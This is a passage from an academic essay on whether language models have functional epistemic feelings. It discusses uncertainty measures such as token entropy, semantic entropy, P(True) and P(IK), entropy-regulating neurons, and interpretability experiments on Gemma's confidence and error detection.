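Stepper and Strack object that many epistemic feelings are "cold". Effort, surprise, familiarity and the feeling of knowing don't seem particularly good or bad. Proust replies, in the part of her article headed *Are all feelings affective?*, that they always have valence but that people notice it only under certain conditions. She borrows an idea from the psychologists Carver and Scheier, who think that affect depends on how fast someone is approaching a goal compared with how fast they expected to. In symbols,

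v = r − r₀

where r is the actual rate of progress, r₀ is the expected rate, and v is the valence, which is positive when things go better than expected. A beginner who expects to solve four crossword clues in an hour and solves six has a v of 2. An expert who expects twenty and solves twenty has a v of 0, and feels little although she is doing much better. Routine remembering is like the expert's crossword, which would explain why the feelings involved seem cold. Proust calls this speculation untested.

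Fernández Velasco and Loev build a similar idea into predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its input and revises its predictions when they are wrong. They propose that changes in the internal organs serve as cues to how quickly error will fall in a mental process, such as a search for a name. On this account, the expected rate is the valence of the feeling, and the feeling both describes how the process is going and directs what to do next, including with the body.

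These experiments are good evidence that bodily signals contribute to epistemic feelings in people, but weaker evidence that nothing else could play the same role. The researchers measured bodily signals or added misleading ones, but did not remove the signals to see whether the feeling disappeared. The vibration under the seat was a cue that raised the judgment regardless of the facts, much as a familiar word in a question does. In both theories of valence, a rate of progress or of falling error guides the person, and a system could compute that rate without organs or muscles.

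Proust herself would not call the result a feeling. She notes that some comparators produce no feeling, such as those that correct a slip before the person notices anything, and a comparator in a language model would presumably be of this kind. But the question about models is whether a state plays the role of a feeling, whatever we call it. Valence contributes a direction and a strength to that role, so a state that plays it should come in degrees, with more of it pushing the system towards continuing or accepting an answer and less of it pushing the system away from doing so.

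### Reports that fit a state

Even if a functional epistemic feeling need not be felt, conceptual or bodily, a model doesn't have one just because its report of a feeling matches some internal state. The most permissive view of feelings in models requires only that match. Without further conditions, every report passes, because everything a model says depends on its internal states. Suppose developers retrain a model that refuses dangerous requests so that it says "I don't feel comfortable with that" instead of "I can't help with that". The new sentence would pass because it matches whatever state leads to refusals, even though the developers changed only the wording.

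A more careful version requires the reported state to work somewhat like the human feeling. When two copies of Anthropic's chatbot Claude talk to each other for a long time, one of them sometimes writes that the exchange has reached diminishing returns, and then changes the subject. The conversation has become repetitive by then, so something in the model apparently responds to the repetition and affects what it does next. Training on long programming tasks might explain this, since a model that keeps trying the same failed fix does badly at them. One objection is that the model may be imitating people, who also say such things before changing the subject and whose conversations it learned from.

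Defenders of the permissive view can answer that what begins as imitation sometimes acquires a function. Models first wrote "but wait" in the middle of a calculation because people do. Researchers then found that inserting such words could make a model recheck its work and catch mistakes, and training that rewards correct answers can reinforce the words because they have this effect.

This is a good answer to the claim that learned expressions of doubt must be empty, but it doesn't show that a state of uncertainty lies behind them. If a researcher can type "but wait" into the text and get the same rechecking, the words are enough to cause it, whatever the model's state was before. Telling whether expressions of doubt have such a state behind them requires a definition that includes what would happen if the state itself were different.

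### Control, integration and report

To count as an epistemic feeling, a state inside a system must vary with how well the system's own processing of a question is going. The state can be inaccurate. For example, people often feel that they know the capital of Australia but wrongly answer Sydney.

The state *s* is available to control if changing *s*, while *q* stays the same, changes how the system handles *q*. Handling includes attempting an answer, searching longer, checking, declining and giving a vaguer reply. The change must also go in the direction that more or less certainty would favour. If A(*q*, *s*) is the chance that the system attempts an answer, then for at least some questions it should be free to decline,

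A(*q*, high *s*) > A(*q*, low *s*)

A model meets the requirement for a given question if it attempts that question 80% of the time when researchers raise *s* and 50% of the time when they lower it. So does a person who keeps trying to recall an actor's name because they feel close to remembering it, and who would have stopped without that feeling.

To count as an epistemic feeling, a state must help control the system it belongs to. A hallway thermometer in a building where the heating runs on a timer doesn't meet this requirement. Its reading can be correct to a tenth of a degree, but holding a match under it would not change the heating. A signal that a probe can read from a model's activations may be like this. Software that sends a model's doubtful questions to a search engine gives the signal some control, just as connecting the thermometer to the boiler would let its reading control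 the heating. But the controlled system is then the model together with the software, so anyone who claims that a signal has control needs to say which system they mean.

For control, the spread of probability over the months, or something that depends on it, would have to affect whether the model names a month at all, or whether it checks first. Varied answers are not enough, since rolling a die also produces them.

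Integration is how widely and flexibly the system uses the state. A state *s* is integrated if it affects more than one kind of task, if its effect depends on other information, such as how serious a mistake would be, and if it changes when the relevant knowledge changes. The feeling of searching for a forgotten name meets all three conditions. Someone who can't think of a colleague's name may search for it when writing a letter or avoid introducing her at a party, and the feeling goes away once a friend supplies the name.

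Suppose a model has a state that makes it decline medical questions but has no effect on history questions. The state works just as strongly when a wrong answer has no consequences, and it still makes the model decline after the user has pasted the correct answer into the conversation. This state has control, since removing it would change what the model does, but it lacks integration because it functions as a fixed response to a topic. The integration requirement preserves the part of Koriat's argument that does not depend on consciousness, because a state whose effect varies with goals leaves the system room not to act on it. The hallway thermometer also lacks integration, and connecting it to the boiler would not help much. Its reading would also need to affect other equipment and have less effect when the building is empty.

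The state *s* is available to report if changing *s*, with the question and the earlier text held constant, changes what the system says about its own certainty. A person who says "it's on the tip of my tongue" meets this condition if she would have said something else without the feeling. The report may be inexact, since putting a feeling into words can distort it, but even a correct report fails if it doesn't depend on the state. A sign with "21 °C" painted on it may match the thermometer beside it on most days, but warming the thermometer won't change the sign. If a model says "I'm not certain" about every village school, whatever the value of *s*, its hedge fails for the same reason.

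The same feeling can lead to control or to report, and either can occur without the other. Arango-Muñoz notes that feeling unsure about something one has just seen can lead a person to look again, or to think about how well they saw it. Reder's participants adjusted their strategy without being able to report that they had, so whatever guided them met the test of control but not of report. Conversely, a model's reports of uncertainty could be accurate and depend on an internal state, while the model still answered every question.

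An epistemic feeling in an adult human normally meets all three conditions, so a state in a model plays the full role only if it does too. Control matters most, because a state without it can only monitor. Report matters less, since it would be odd to deny functional uncertainty to the monkeys that pressed the star just because they could not talk about it. A language model can say how certain it is, so if a state guides its refusals but never affects what it says about its certainty, that state plays only the part of the role that people share with monkeys.

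## Token entropy, semantic entropy and self-evaluated correctness

When a model is asked a question such as what the capital of Australia is, researchers can score its uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to the next token, from how much its answers vary when they repeat the question, or from its judgment of whether an answer is right. To judge whether a score could be a feeling, we need to know who or what computes it and whether the model ever has access to the result.

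### Token entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. For the next token, it is

H = −Σ P(v) ln P(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and P(v) is the probability the model gives to v after the text so far. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when every token is equally likely. The unit is the nat, or the bit if the logarithm has base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

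In the village school example, the model gave 31% to March, 27% to April and 22% to May. If the other nine months share the remaining 20% equally, the entropy is 1.81 nats, about the same as for six equally likely months.

The model produces the probabilities, but software outside the model computes the entropy from them. To score a whole answer, the software takes the average or highest entropy across the answer's tokens. A simpler score is the average log-probability of the tokens the model output.

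Entropy can be high even when a model does not lack knowledge. The distribution over four possible next words after "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of 1.21 nats, although any of them would be acceptable. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that such scores also depend on the length of the answer. They cannot distinguish a lack of knowledge from variability that would remain however much the model knew.

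Token entropy still provides some information about errors. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that when a model reasons in steps, its entropy rises sharply at the first wrong step and stays higher in the faulty steps that follow. But *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns against inferring much from the level of entropy alone, because it can be high during a useful search among alternatives as well as during confusion, and low when the model has settled too early on a wrong path.

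### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to separate uncertainty about what to say from uncertainty about how to word it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model may give a different one each time.

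Their software puts the same question to the model ten times and samples an answer each time. A second language model then judges which answers mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) = Σ P(s)

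Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning, s is an answer in that group, and P(s) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in s. If the token probabilities are unavailable, one can use the share of samples in each group as P(c), which works about as well.

Suppose ten samples about the capital of Australia come out as follows.

| Answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | Canberra |
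| It's Canberra | 1 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 1 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 2 | Sydney |
| It's Sydney | 2 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 1 | Melbourne |

If every wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is

−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.70 nats

Over meanings, with five answers for Canberra, four for Sydney and one for Melbourne, it is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94 nats

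The other 0.75 nats came from the choice of wording and have nothing to do with geography.

Removing this part makes entropy a much better predictor of mistakes. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, report a still higher AUROC of 0.88 for a newer variant on the trivia collection TriviaQA, where token entropy reached 0.65.

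The result depends on how the second model groups the answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The second model put these in different groups, so the score was high even though all the answers agreed.

Semantic entropy also depends on how the software samples. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which a small model output "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, while five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. The paper concludes that the model was sure of its token but unsure of its answer. But five draws from a distribution with zero entropy would all have been the same. The samples must have either come from a flatter distribution, for instance because of a different sampling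 setting, or differed in the text before the letter.

A more serious weakness is that semantic entropy can't detect consistent errors. If all ten sampled answers are Sydney, semantic entropy is zero. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment with fifteen samples per question, in which the AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for consistent errors. The paper itself found that reasoning before answering makes errors more consistent. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes of the model's activations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

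This weakness limits semantic entropy as an error detector, but people make the same kind of mistake. Someone who can only think of Sydney will feel sure of it. Steyvers and Peters compare repeated sampling with a later theory of Koriat's, on which a person's certainty depends on how well the candidate answers that come to mind agree. On that theory, a person's certainty would be no better than semantic entropy at detecting consistent errors.

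### P(True) and P(IK)

Self-evaluated correctness comes from asking the model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), which is used after the model answers, and P(IK), short for "I know", which is used before.

To obtain P(True), researchers sample an answer and put it in a new prompt with the question. The prompt asks whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false, and

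P(True) = P("(A)" | question, proposed answer, options)

The model computes this number as it does any other next-token probability, and the software only reads it. So the model itself evaluates the answer, although it does so because someone asked it to.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, mathematical word problems and programming. When every prompt contained the same six solved examples, the largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was poorly calibrated. For instance, P(True) was above 50% for nearly all of its arithmetic answers. Calibration improved when the prompt contained twenty examples from the task being tested. Larger models generally evaluated their answers better.

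Newer results fit that trend. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) found that P(True) ranked answers little better than chance on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. With larger models, *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports that P(True) detected failures with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84, about the same as the entropy of the candidate answers. Asking those models for a percentage instead gave AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.59.

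P(IK) is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output to the model, called a value head, which turns the vector at the last token of the question into a score z. Then

P(IK) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

An untrained head gives meaningless scores, so the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question, graded each one as right or wrong, and trained the head and the rest of the model on the results. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".

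After training on trivia, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, which it hadn't been trained on, but only 0.61 on passages with a missing word. P(IK) also depended on what was in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

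Researchers now use the name P(IK) for quantities with quite different origins. In *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), it comes from a small classifier that reads the activations of a model whose weights stay fixed, so it is a probe. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), it is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the answer key. That share measures how well the model performs on the question, and involves no assessment by the model. Fu and colleagues ask the model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute

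J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, J is 0.75. The model itself makes this assessment, as it does for P(True). A finding that "P(IK)" predicts a model's errors might therefore be about a judgment by the model, information in its activations, or only a record of how often it succeeds.

### The measurement and the state

Suppose a teacher asks a pupil for the capital of Australia on ten different days and gets Canberra five times, Sydney four times and Melbourne once. The teacher can calculate that the entropy of these answers is 0.94 nats. The pupil can't know this on the first day, because nine of the answers don't exist yet. On later days the pupil could at least remember earlier answers, but a model generates each sample from the question alone, with no memory of the others.

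In an ordinary conversation the model answers once, so nobody computes a semantic entropy. A state available to control would have to affect the answer, but researchers can change the semantic entropy without changing the model. If they tell the second model to treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the same answer, the semantic entropy for the BSkyB question falls, and the first model answers as before.

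Token entropy is more closely tied to the model's computation, because it summarises a distribution that the model computes for every token it outputs. But attention at later tokens can't use that distribution, because it takes as input only the vectors that enter each layer, and the model computes the distribution after the last layer. If the model later expresses doubt that reflects the spread of probability over the months, it must be using earlier activations that helped to produce the spread.

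An entropy computed by an observer therefore at best measures a state that might play the role of a feeling. A weaker form of the same objection applies to P(True), which the model computes itself, but in response to a prompt that most conversations never contain.

Defenders of a functional feeling can reply that the feeling would be the state that entropy measures, not the entropy value itself. The pupil may feel unsure on the first day, and whatever makes her feel unsure may also make her answers vary from day to day. The teacher's entropy would then be a good measure of a state the pupil has. Likewise, something in a model's activations might make its answers vary, and might also affect whether it answers and what it says about its confidence.

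Farquhar and colleagues come close to the observer's side of this argument. They say their results suggest that models are better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but that "they just don't know they know what they don't know". Repeated sampling supports the first claim but can't establish the second, because the variety of a model's answers doesn't show what information is available while the model produces a single answer.

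### Reading semantic entropy from one activation

Estimating semantic entropy takes a lot of computation. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), it typically requires about ten full answers per question, and the number of comparisons between answers can grow with the square of the number of answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate it from a single run. This is possible only if the activations in that run already contain information about how much the answers would vary.

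For each question, researchers saved an activation from one run of the model, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into those with high and low entropy and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart from the saved activation. The classifier's AUROC on new questions was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the subject. It did almost as well with the activation at the last token of the question, before the model had output any of its answer.

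The type of question explains some of this success. The highest scores came partly from a set of biomedical questions, many of which have yes-or-no answers. Such questions allow few different answers, so a probe can do well by recognising them.

Another experiment addresses this worry by keeping the question the same. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe was trained only on questions without passages, yet its estimated probability of high entropy also fell, from around 90% without the passage. The probe could be responding to the presence of any passage, so adding an irrelevant one would make the test stricter. Kadavath and colleagues ran this kind of control for P(IK) and found that good hints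 for a math problem raised the score, while hints from a different problem lowered it.

Kossen and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. On subjects absent from the training data, the semantic entropy probes detected errors better than these correctness probes, by about 8 AUROC points for Llama-2-7B and 10 for Mistral-7B. One explanation they offer is that semantic uncertainty is a property of the model, so the model's activations are more likely to contain it than correctness, which also depends on the outside world.

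This probe result is good evidence that a single run contains a correlate of semantic entropy. The model's internal state in that run varies with how much its answers would differ in meaning across repeated runs. But, as with any probe, the model itself may not use the information.

### Neurons that regulate entropy

There is also evidence that some parts of a model change the entropy of its predictions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA-2 7B. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that the feed-forward part of a layer computes. Entropy neurons are in the last layer, and they make the model's predictions less confident with little effect on which token is most likely.

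Entropy neurons act through a rescaling step. Just before the model converts its final vector into token scores, it divides the vector by a measure of its size. An entropy neuron lengthens the vector in directions that hardly affect any token's score. The division then shrinks the rest of the vector, including the parts that do affect the scores.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, with an entropy of 0.44 nats. If an entropy neuron halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy rises to 0.83 nats. The order of the tokens stays the same.

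Training rewards this because it penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lowering p from 99% to 95% increases the penalty by only 0.04, but raising p from 0.1% to 1% reduces it by 2.3. A model that is sometimes confidently wrong therefore benefits from being a little less confident. Stolfo and colleagues describe the neurons as a hedging mechanism.

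The researchers observed this when GPT-2 Small read the same 100 tokens twice. During the second copy, the model could predict each token from the first, and its entropy fell sharply. One entropy neuron became more active and kept entropy from falling further. When the researchers held that neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, entropy dropped by up to another 70%.

Later experiments support the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that disabling three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the prediction error by only 0.1%. Disabling the neurons had almost no effect in versions of the model without the rescaling step. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) disabled 30 entropy neurons in each of three more recent models, which lowered the entropy. Disabling 50 random neurons in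 the same layer changed almost nothing.

Kuleshova and colleagues also found that entropy neurons can make entropy a worse guide to errors. When a model answers from a document, some of its attention copies words from the document, which makes correct answers more likely and lowers the entropy. But the copying also activates entropy neurons, which raise the entropy again. A correct answer copied from the document can therefore look uncertain. In tests on two collections, the highest token entropy in an answer had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.67 for detecting answers the documents did not support.

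The evidence from entropy neurons is stronger than that from the probes in one respect, because changing the neurons changes the output. But these neurons control only the spread of probability over the next token. Changing them barely affects the text if the software always picks the most probable token, and only changes how much the answers vary if it samples. They sit in the last layer, so they could hardly make a later sentence more hesitant except by changing which token the software draws. The experiments show that models regulate their confidence internally, but don't connect this to declining a question, checking an answer or reporting doubt.

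### Comparison with knowing and certainty

P(IK) resembles the feeling of knowing. Both precede an answer, concern the chance of producing one, come in degrees, and respond to useful material such as a hint. But the value head that outputs P(IK) was trained on graded answers, 30 per question, and a person's feeling of knowing needs no such grading. The feeling can also keep a person searching for the answer, whereas P(IK) goes to the researchers and the model doesn't use it.

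Fu and colleagues avoid part of this problem with their yes-or-no question, which a model can answer without an added head. In their Qwen2.5 models, the information behind the answer was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier work had located stored facts about a third of the way through. They take this as a sign that the model is judging its knowledge, not just recalling a fact. When they repeated the question while the model worked through mathematical problems, both the "yes" and "no" judgments became more certain as the reasoning grew longer. This is only partly like Koriat's letter experiment, in which having more letters in mind, right or wrong, only strengthened the feeling.

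P(IK) and the feeling of knowing also predict different things. In Hart's experiments, the feeling partly distinguished answers that were in memory from those that were not. P(IK) predicts whether the model's answers will be correct, and they can be correct without knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that names numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four.

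*Knowing Without Naming* tested Hart's distinction directly, though with P(True). It separated failures where the model had the answer available but didn't produce it from failures where it didn't have the answer. P(True) was good at detecting failures, but its AUROC for telling the two kinds apart was between 0.47 and 0.61, not clearly better than guessing in any setting.

A score could also predict many of a model's errors by tracking how hard questions are in general, without measuring what that model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's P(IK) averaged 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 48% and 41%. These differences are in the right direction but small. *Operational Proto-Introspection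 in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that once question difficulty was taken into account, a model's activations early in its reasoning added little to predictions of which questions it would get right. The activations did help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot do.

P(True) corresponds to the feeling of certainty, since both concern an answer that already exists. A person's certainty can draw on how easily the answer came to her. P(True) is obtained by showing the model the answer as text in a prompt, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that models usually have no explicit way to tell whether they wrote that text. P(True) may therefore be more like grading someone else's work than feeling sure of one's own.

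In one variation, Kadavath and colleagues put five sampled answers in the prompt before asking the model about one of them. This improved P(True) considerably on questions with short answers. This method resembles Koriat's theory of certainty more closely than semantic entropy does, because the model that judges the answers has them all in its prompt. But the researchers' software put them there, whereas a person who has finished a sum can sense a mistake without being shown her other attempts or asked to check. Steyvers and Peters suggest that language models may not form a separate evaluation of their answers unless a prompt tells them to.

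## Whether confidence is read off the answer or computed separately

A typist who hits the wrong key often knows it before she looks at the screen. If her confidence came only from the process that moved her finger, it would favour the key she hit, so she must have a second source of information. The same reasoning applies to a language model. If its confidence in "Sydney" is just the probability that made it output "Sydney", it has no basis for preferring another answer afterwards. Psychologists have worked out how confidence should behave with and without a second source, and researchers at Google DeepMind have used their theory to interpret what happens inside a model after it answers.

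### One variable or two

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe three models of how people form confidence in their decisions. Suppose someone watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether it is drifting right ("plus") or left ("minus"). The true direction, d, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. She gets a noisy impression of it, x, with mean d and variance 1. She chooses "plus" when x is above zero and "minus" when x is below zero, and she is right 84% of the time.

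In the first-order model, x also fixes her confidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she chose correctly is

z = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

If x is 0.3, she chooses "plus" with 65% confidence, and if x is −0.3, she chooses "minus" with the same confidence. Her confidence drops to 50% when x is zero. It can't go lower, so she can be unsure but can't conclude that she has made a mistake, because any evidence that made the other answer more likely would also have made her choose it.

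The second-order model adds a variable y, which also depends on the true direction but has noise of its own. The process that evaluates her choice uses y. It has no access to x, but it has information about which choice she made and how reliable her choices are. If x and y have independent noise and she chose "plus", the odds that she is right are

z / (1 − z) = [P(y | d = +1) / P(y | d = −1)] × [P("plus" | d = +1) / P("plus" | d = −1)]

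Suppose y also has a variance of 1 and equals −1.2. The first ratio is then e^(−2.4), or 0.091, so y favours "minus" by 11 to 1. The second ratio is 0.841 / 0.159, or 5.3, because she chooses "plus" that much more often when it is right. Their product gives odds of 0.48 that "plus" is right, which is a confidence of 0.32. She chose "plus" and now thinks she was probably wrong, which Fleming and Daw count as a detected error.

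With these numbers, she detects an error whenever y contradicts her choice by more than 0.83. That happens on 57% of her wrong choices and 3% of her right ones. She detects errors less often as the noise in x and y becomes more correlated, and she can't detect any when x and y are identical, which is the first-order model.

In the third model, which Fleming and Daw call postdecisional, the person keeps her first impression and goes on collecting evidence after choosing, with no separate evaluator. If x was 0.3 and a later impression is −1.2, her confidence in "plus" falls to 14%, so she detects the error in this case too.

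| Information used to judge the choice of "plus" | Confidence |
|---|---|
| x = 0.3, the impression behind the choice | 65% |
| x = 0.3 and a later impression of −1.2 | 14% |
| y = −1.2 and the fact that she chose "plus" | 32% |
| y = −1.2 alone | 8% |

Only the second-order model treats the choice itself as evidence. The choice adds nothing in the postdecisional model, because the person still has the impression that led to it, but in the second-order model it raises her confidence in "plus" from 8% to 32%. Fleming and Daw therefore predicted that people who choose before rating their confidence would distinguish better between their right and wrong choices, and be less confident on average, than people who rate first. Someone who rates first, with y at −1.2, has made no choice for y to contradict and would be 92% confident in "minus".

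Experiments on people largely support this. In one, participants judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied, and their confidence tracked their accuracy better when they rated it after deciding rather than before. Their average confidence was also lower, but not significantly. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which people evaluated their decisions more efficiently when they had information about their own response. Average confidence fell in only one of the two. Fleming and Daw also describe an experiment in which magnetic pulses over the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, changed people's confidence but not their accuracy. The change in confidence depended on whether the pulses matched the response.

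### The state at the end of an answer

In a language model, the token probabilities correspond to x, because they select the answer. A second-order model would also need something like y. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model forms a separate evaluation before anyone asks for one. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

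Gemma first answered trivia questions in a few words, without reasoning. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a line break and an instruction to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma can attend only to earlier text, so the activation at the line break can depend on the question and answer but not on the instruction. Changing this activation should change the rating if the activation already contains an evaluation that the rating draws on, but should have little effect if Gemma works out its confidence only when asked.

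To make a steering vector, the researchers took the average activation for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. At the higher of the two main strengths, steering moved the activation by more than the usual distance between activations for different questions. A general disturbance to the model is unlikely to explain the results, though, because the same procedure one token later had no effect.

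A swap experiment gives better evidence about what the activation contains. The researchers replaced the line-break activation for one question with the activation for another. When they gave a high-rated answer the activation from a low-rated one, Gemma's rating of it fell. The opposite swap raised the rating of a low-rated answer, and swaps between answers with similar ratings didn't produce these shifts. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, so the result meets the condition for report.

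Kumaran and colleagues also blocked attention between particular tokens to find how information about the answer reaches the rating. When they stopped the last token of the prompt, where Gemma outputs its rating, from attending to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. In a shorter version of the prompt, stopping that token from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Gemma therefore wasn't evaluating the answer from scratch when it rated it.

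The line break isn't the only route, though. With the longer prompt, blocking all attention to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and letting only the line break attend to the answer reduced this to 40%. In another test, replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced Gemma's confidence to the lowest rating. Restoring the original line-break activation in a single layer recovered about 24% of the lost confidence.

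Interventions at the positions where Gemma generates the answer had no such effects. The colon just before the answer produces the probabilities for its first token, so a first-order rating should depend on the activation there. Steering, restoring or erasing that activation didn't change the rating, and neither did steering at the first token of the answer, which helps to produce the second. A probe could recover about 20% of the variation in ratings from the colon and about 75% from the line break. Some information about confidence seems to be present before Gemma answers, but it has little effect on the rating.

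The researchers then compared the ratings with the log-probabilities of the answer tokens. Six summaries of the log-probabilities, including their average, minimum and variance, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Line-break activations explained a further 38%. Gemma's ratings of the same answers in two different prompts shared only about 40% of their variation, so much of the unexplained variation may not be stable across prompts.

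The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first-order account. A probe can draw on thousands of numbers in an activation, including any that indicate the topic, and Gemma may give lower ratings to answers about some topics. Log-probabilities also depend on how the model words an answer, as the difference between token entropy and semantic entropy shows. The result is good evidence that stated confidence isn't read off token probabilities, but a measure of Gemma's uncertainty over meanings rather than wordings might explain more of it.

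The claim that Gemma evaluates its answers without being asked also needs a qualification, because the later prompt may have encouraged an evaluation. A model has the same activations whether it generated an answer or a researcher pasted it in, as long as the preceding text is identical. Here the text differed. When Gemma first answered, its prompt began with the confidence instructions, while the later prompt began by announcing a question with an answer the model had given before. Even so, like epistemic feelings in people, the state at the line break forms before any request for a rating, comes in degrees, and affects what the model reports.

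### Detecting errors

If Gemma has a second variable, it should be able to reject some of its own answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, by several of the same researchers and Daw, tested this on 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma answered each question and rated its confidence. In a second prompt, it was given the question and its answer and had to output Y or N for whether the answer was correct. In a third prompt, which added this verdict, it was asked what it believed the correct answer was.

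Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Still, more than four-fifths of the answers it rejected were wrong. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first try to 79.2% on the second. Gemma changed 856 of its 1,764 wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were correct.

Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with detecting errors. Gemma had to give its first answers without reasoning, but its second answers were often longer and included reasoning. To find out how much the verdict contributed, researchers could have Gemma answer again at similar length without seeing its first answer. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, but the third prompt contained its written verdict, Y or N, and that letter alone could have caused the difference. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*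 (2026), by the same group, studies control more directly in a task where models can abstain.

The main evidence for a second variable comes from the wrong answers, where stated confidence predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.737 and log-probability with one of 0.481, no better than guessing. A table in the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures, 0.703 and 0.530, but the gap is still large. If the verdict depended on the probabilities that selected the answer, Gemma should have rejected its less probable answers more often.

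These figures measure how well two of Gemma's judgments agree, not how accurate either one is. Stated confidence was no better than log-probability at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76 respectively. Other studies disagree about which predicts correctness better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same. So Gemma's evaluation appears to use different information than the token probabilities, but it isn't clearly more accurate.

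The activation at the line break predicted the verdict on wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.958, although it came before the instruction to verify. It also influenced the verdict somewhat. When the researchers replaced the answer with averages, Gemma could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and restoring the line-break activation brought back about 74% of that ability. Erasing this activation alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

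The signal might only reflect how hard a question was for Gemma. To check, the researchers measured how often Gemma got each question right in 20 samples. The probe direction for this success rate was almost perpendicular to the one for the verdict. This is weak evidence that the signal reflects more than difficulty, since most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Better evidence is that line-break activations improved predictions that already took the success rate into account, raising the AUROC for which answers Gemma would change from 0.919 to 0.958.

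The activations also weakly predicted which errors Gemma could correct. Among the 856 wrong answers that it changed, they predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence and the strength of the verdict were both close to chance. This suggests that Gemma's confidence ratings leave out some of the information in its activations about whether it can correct an error.

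### Rereading as a new question

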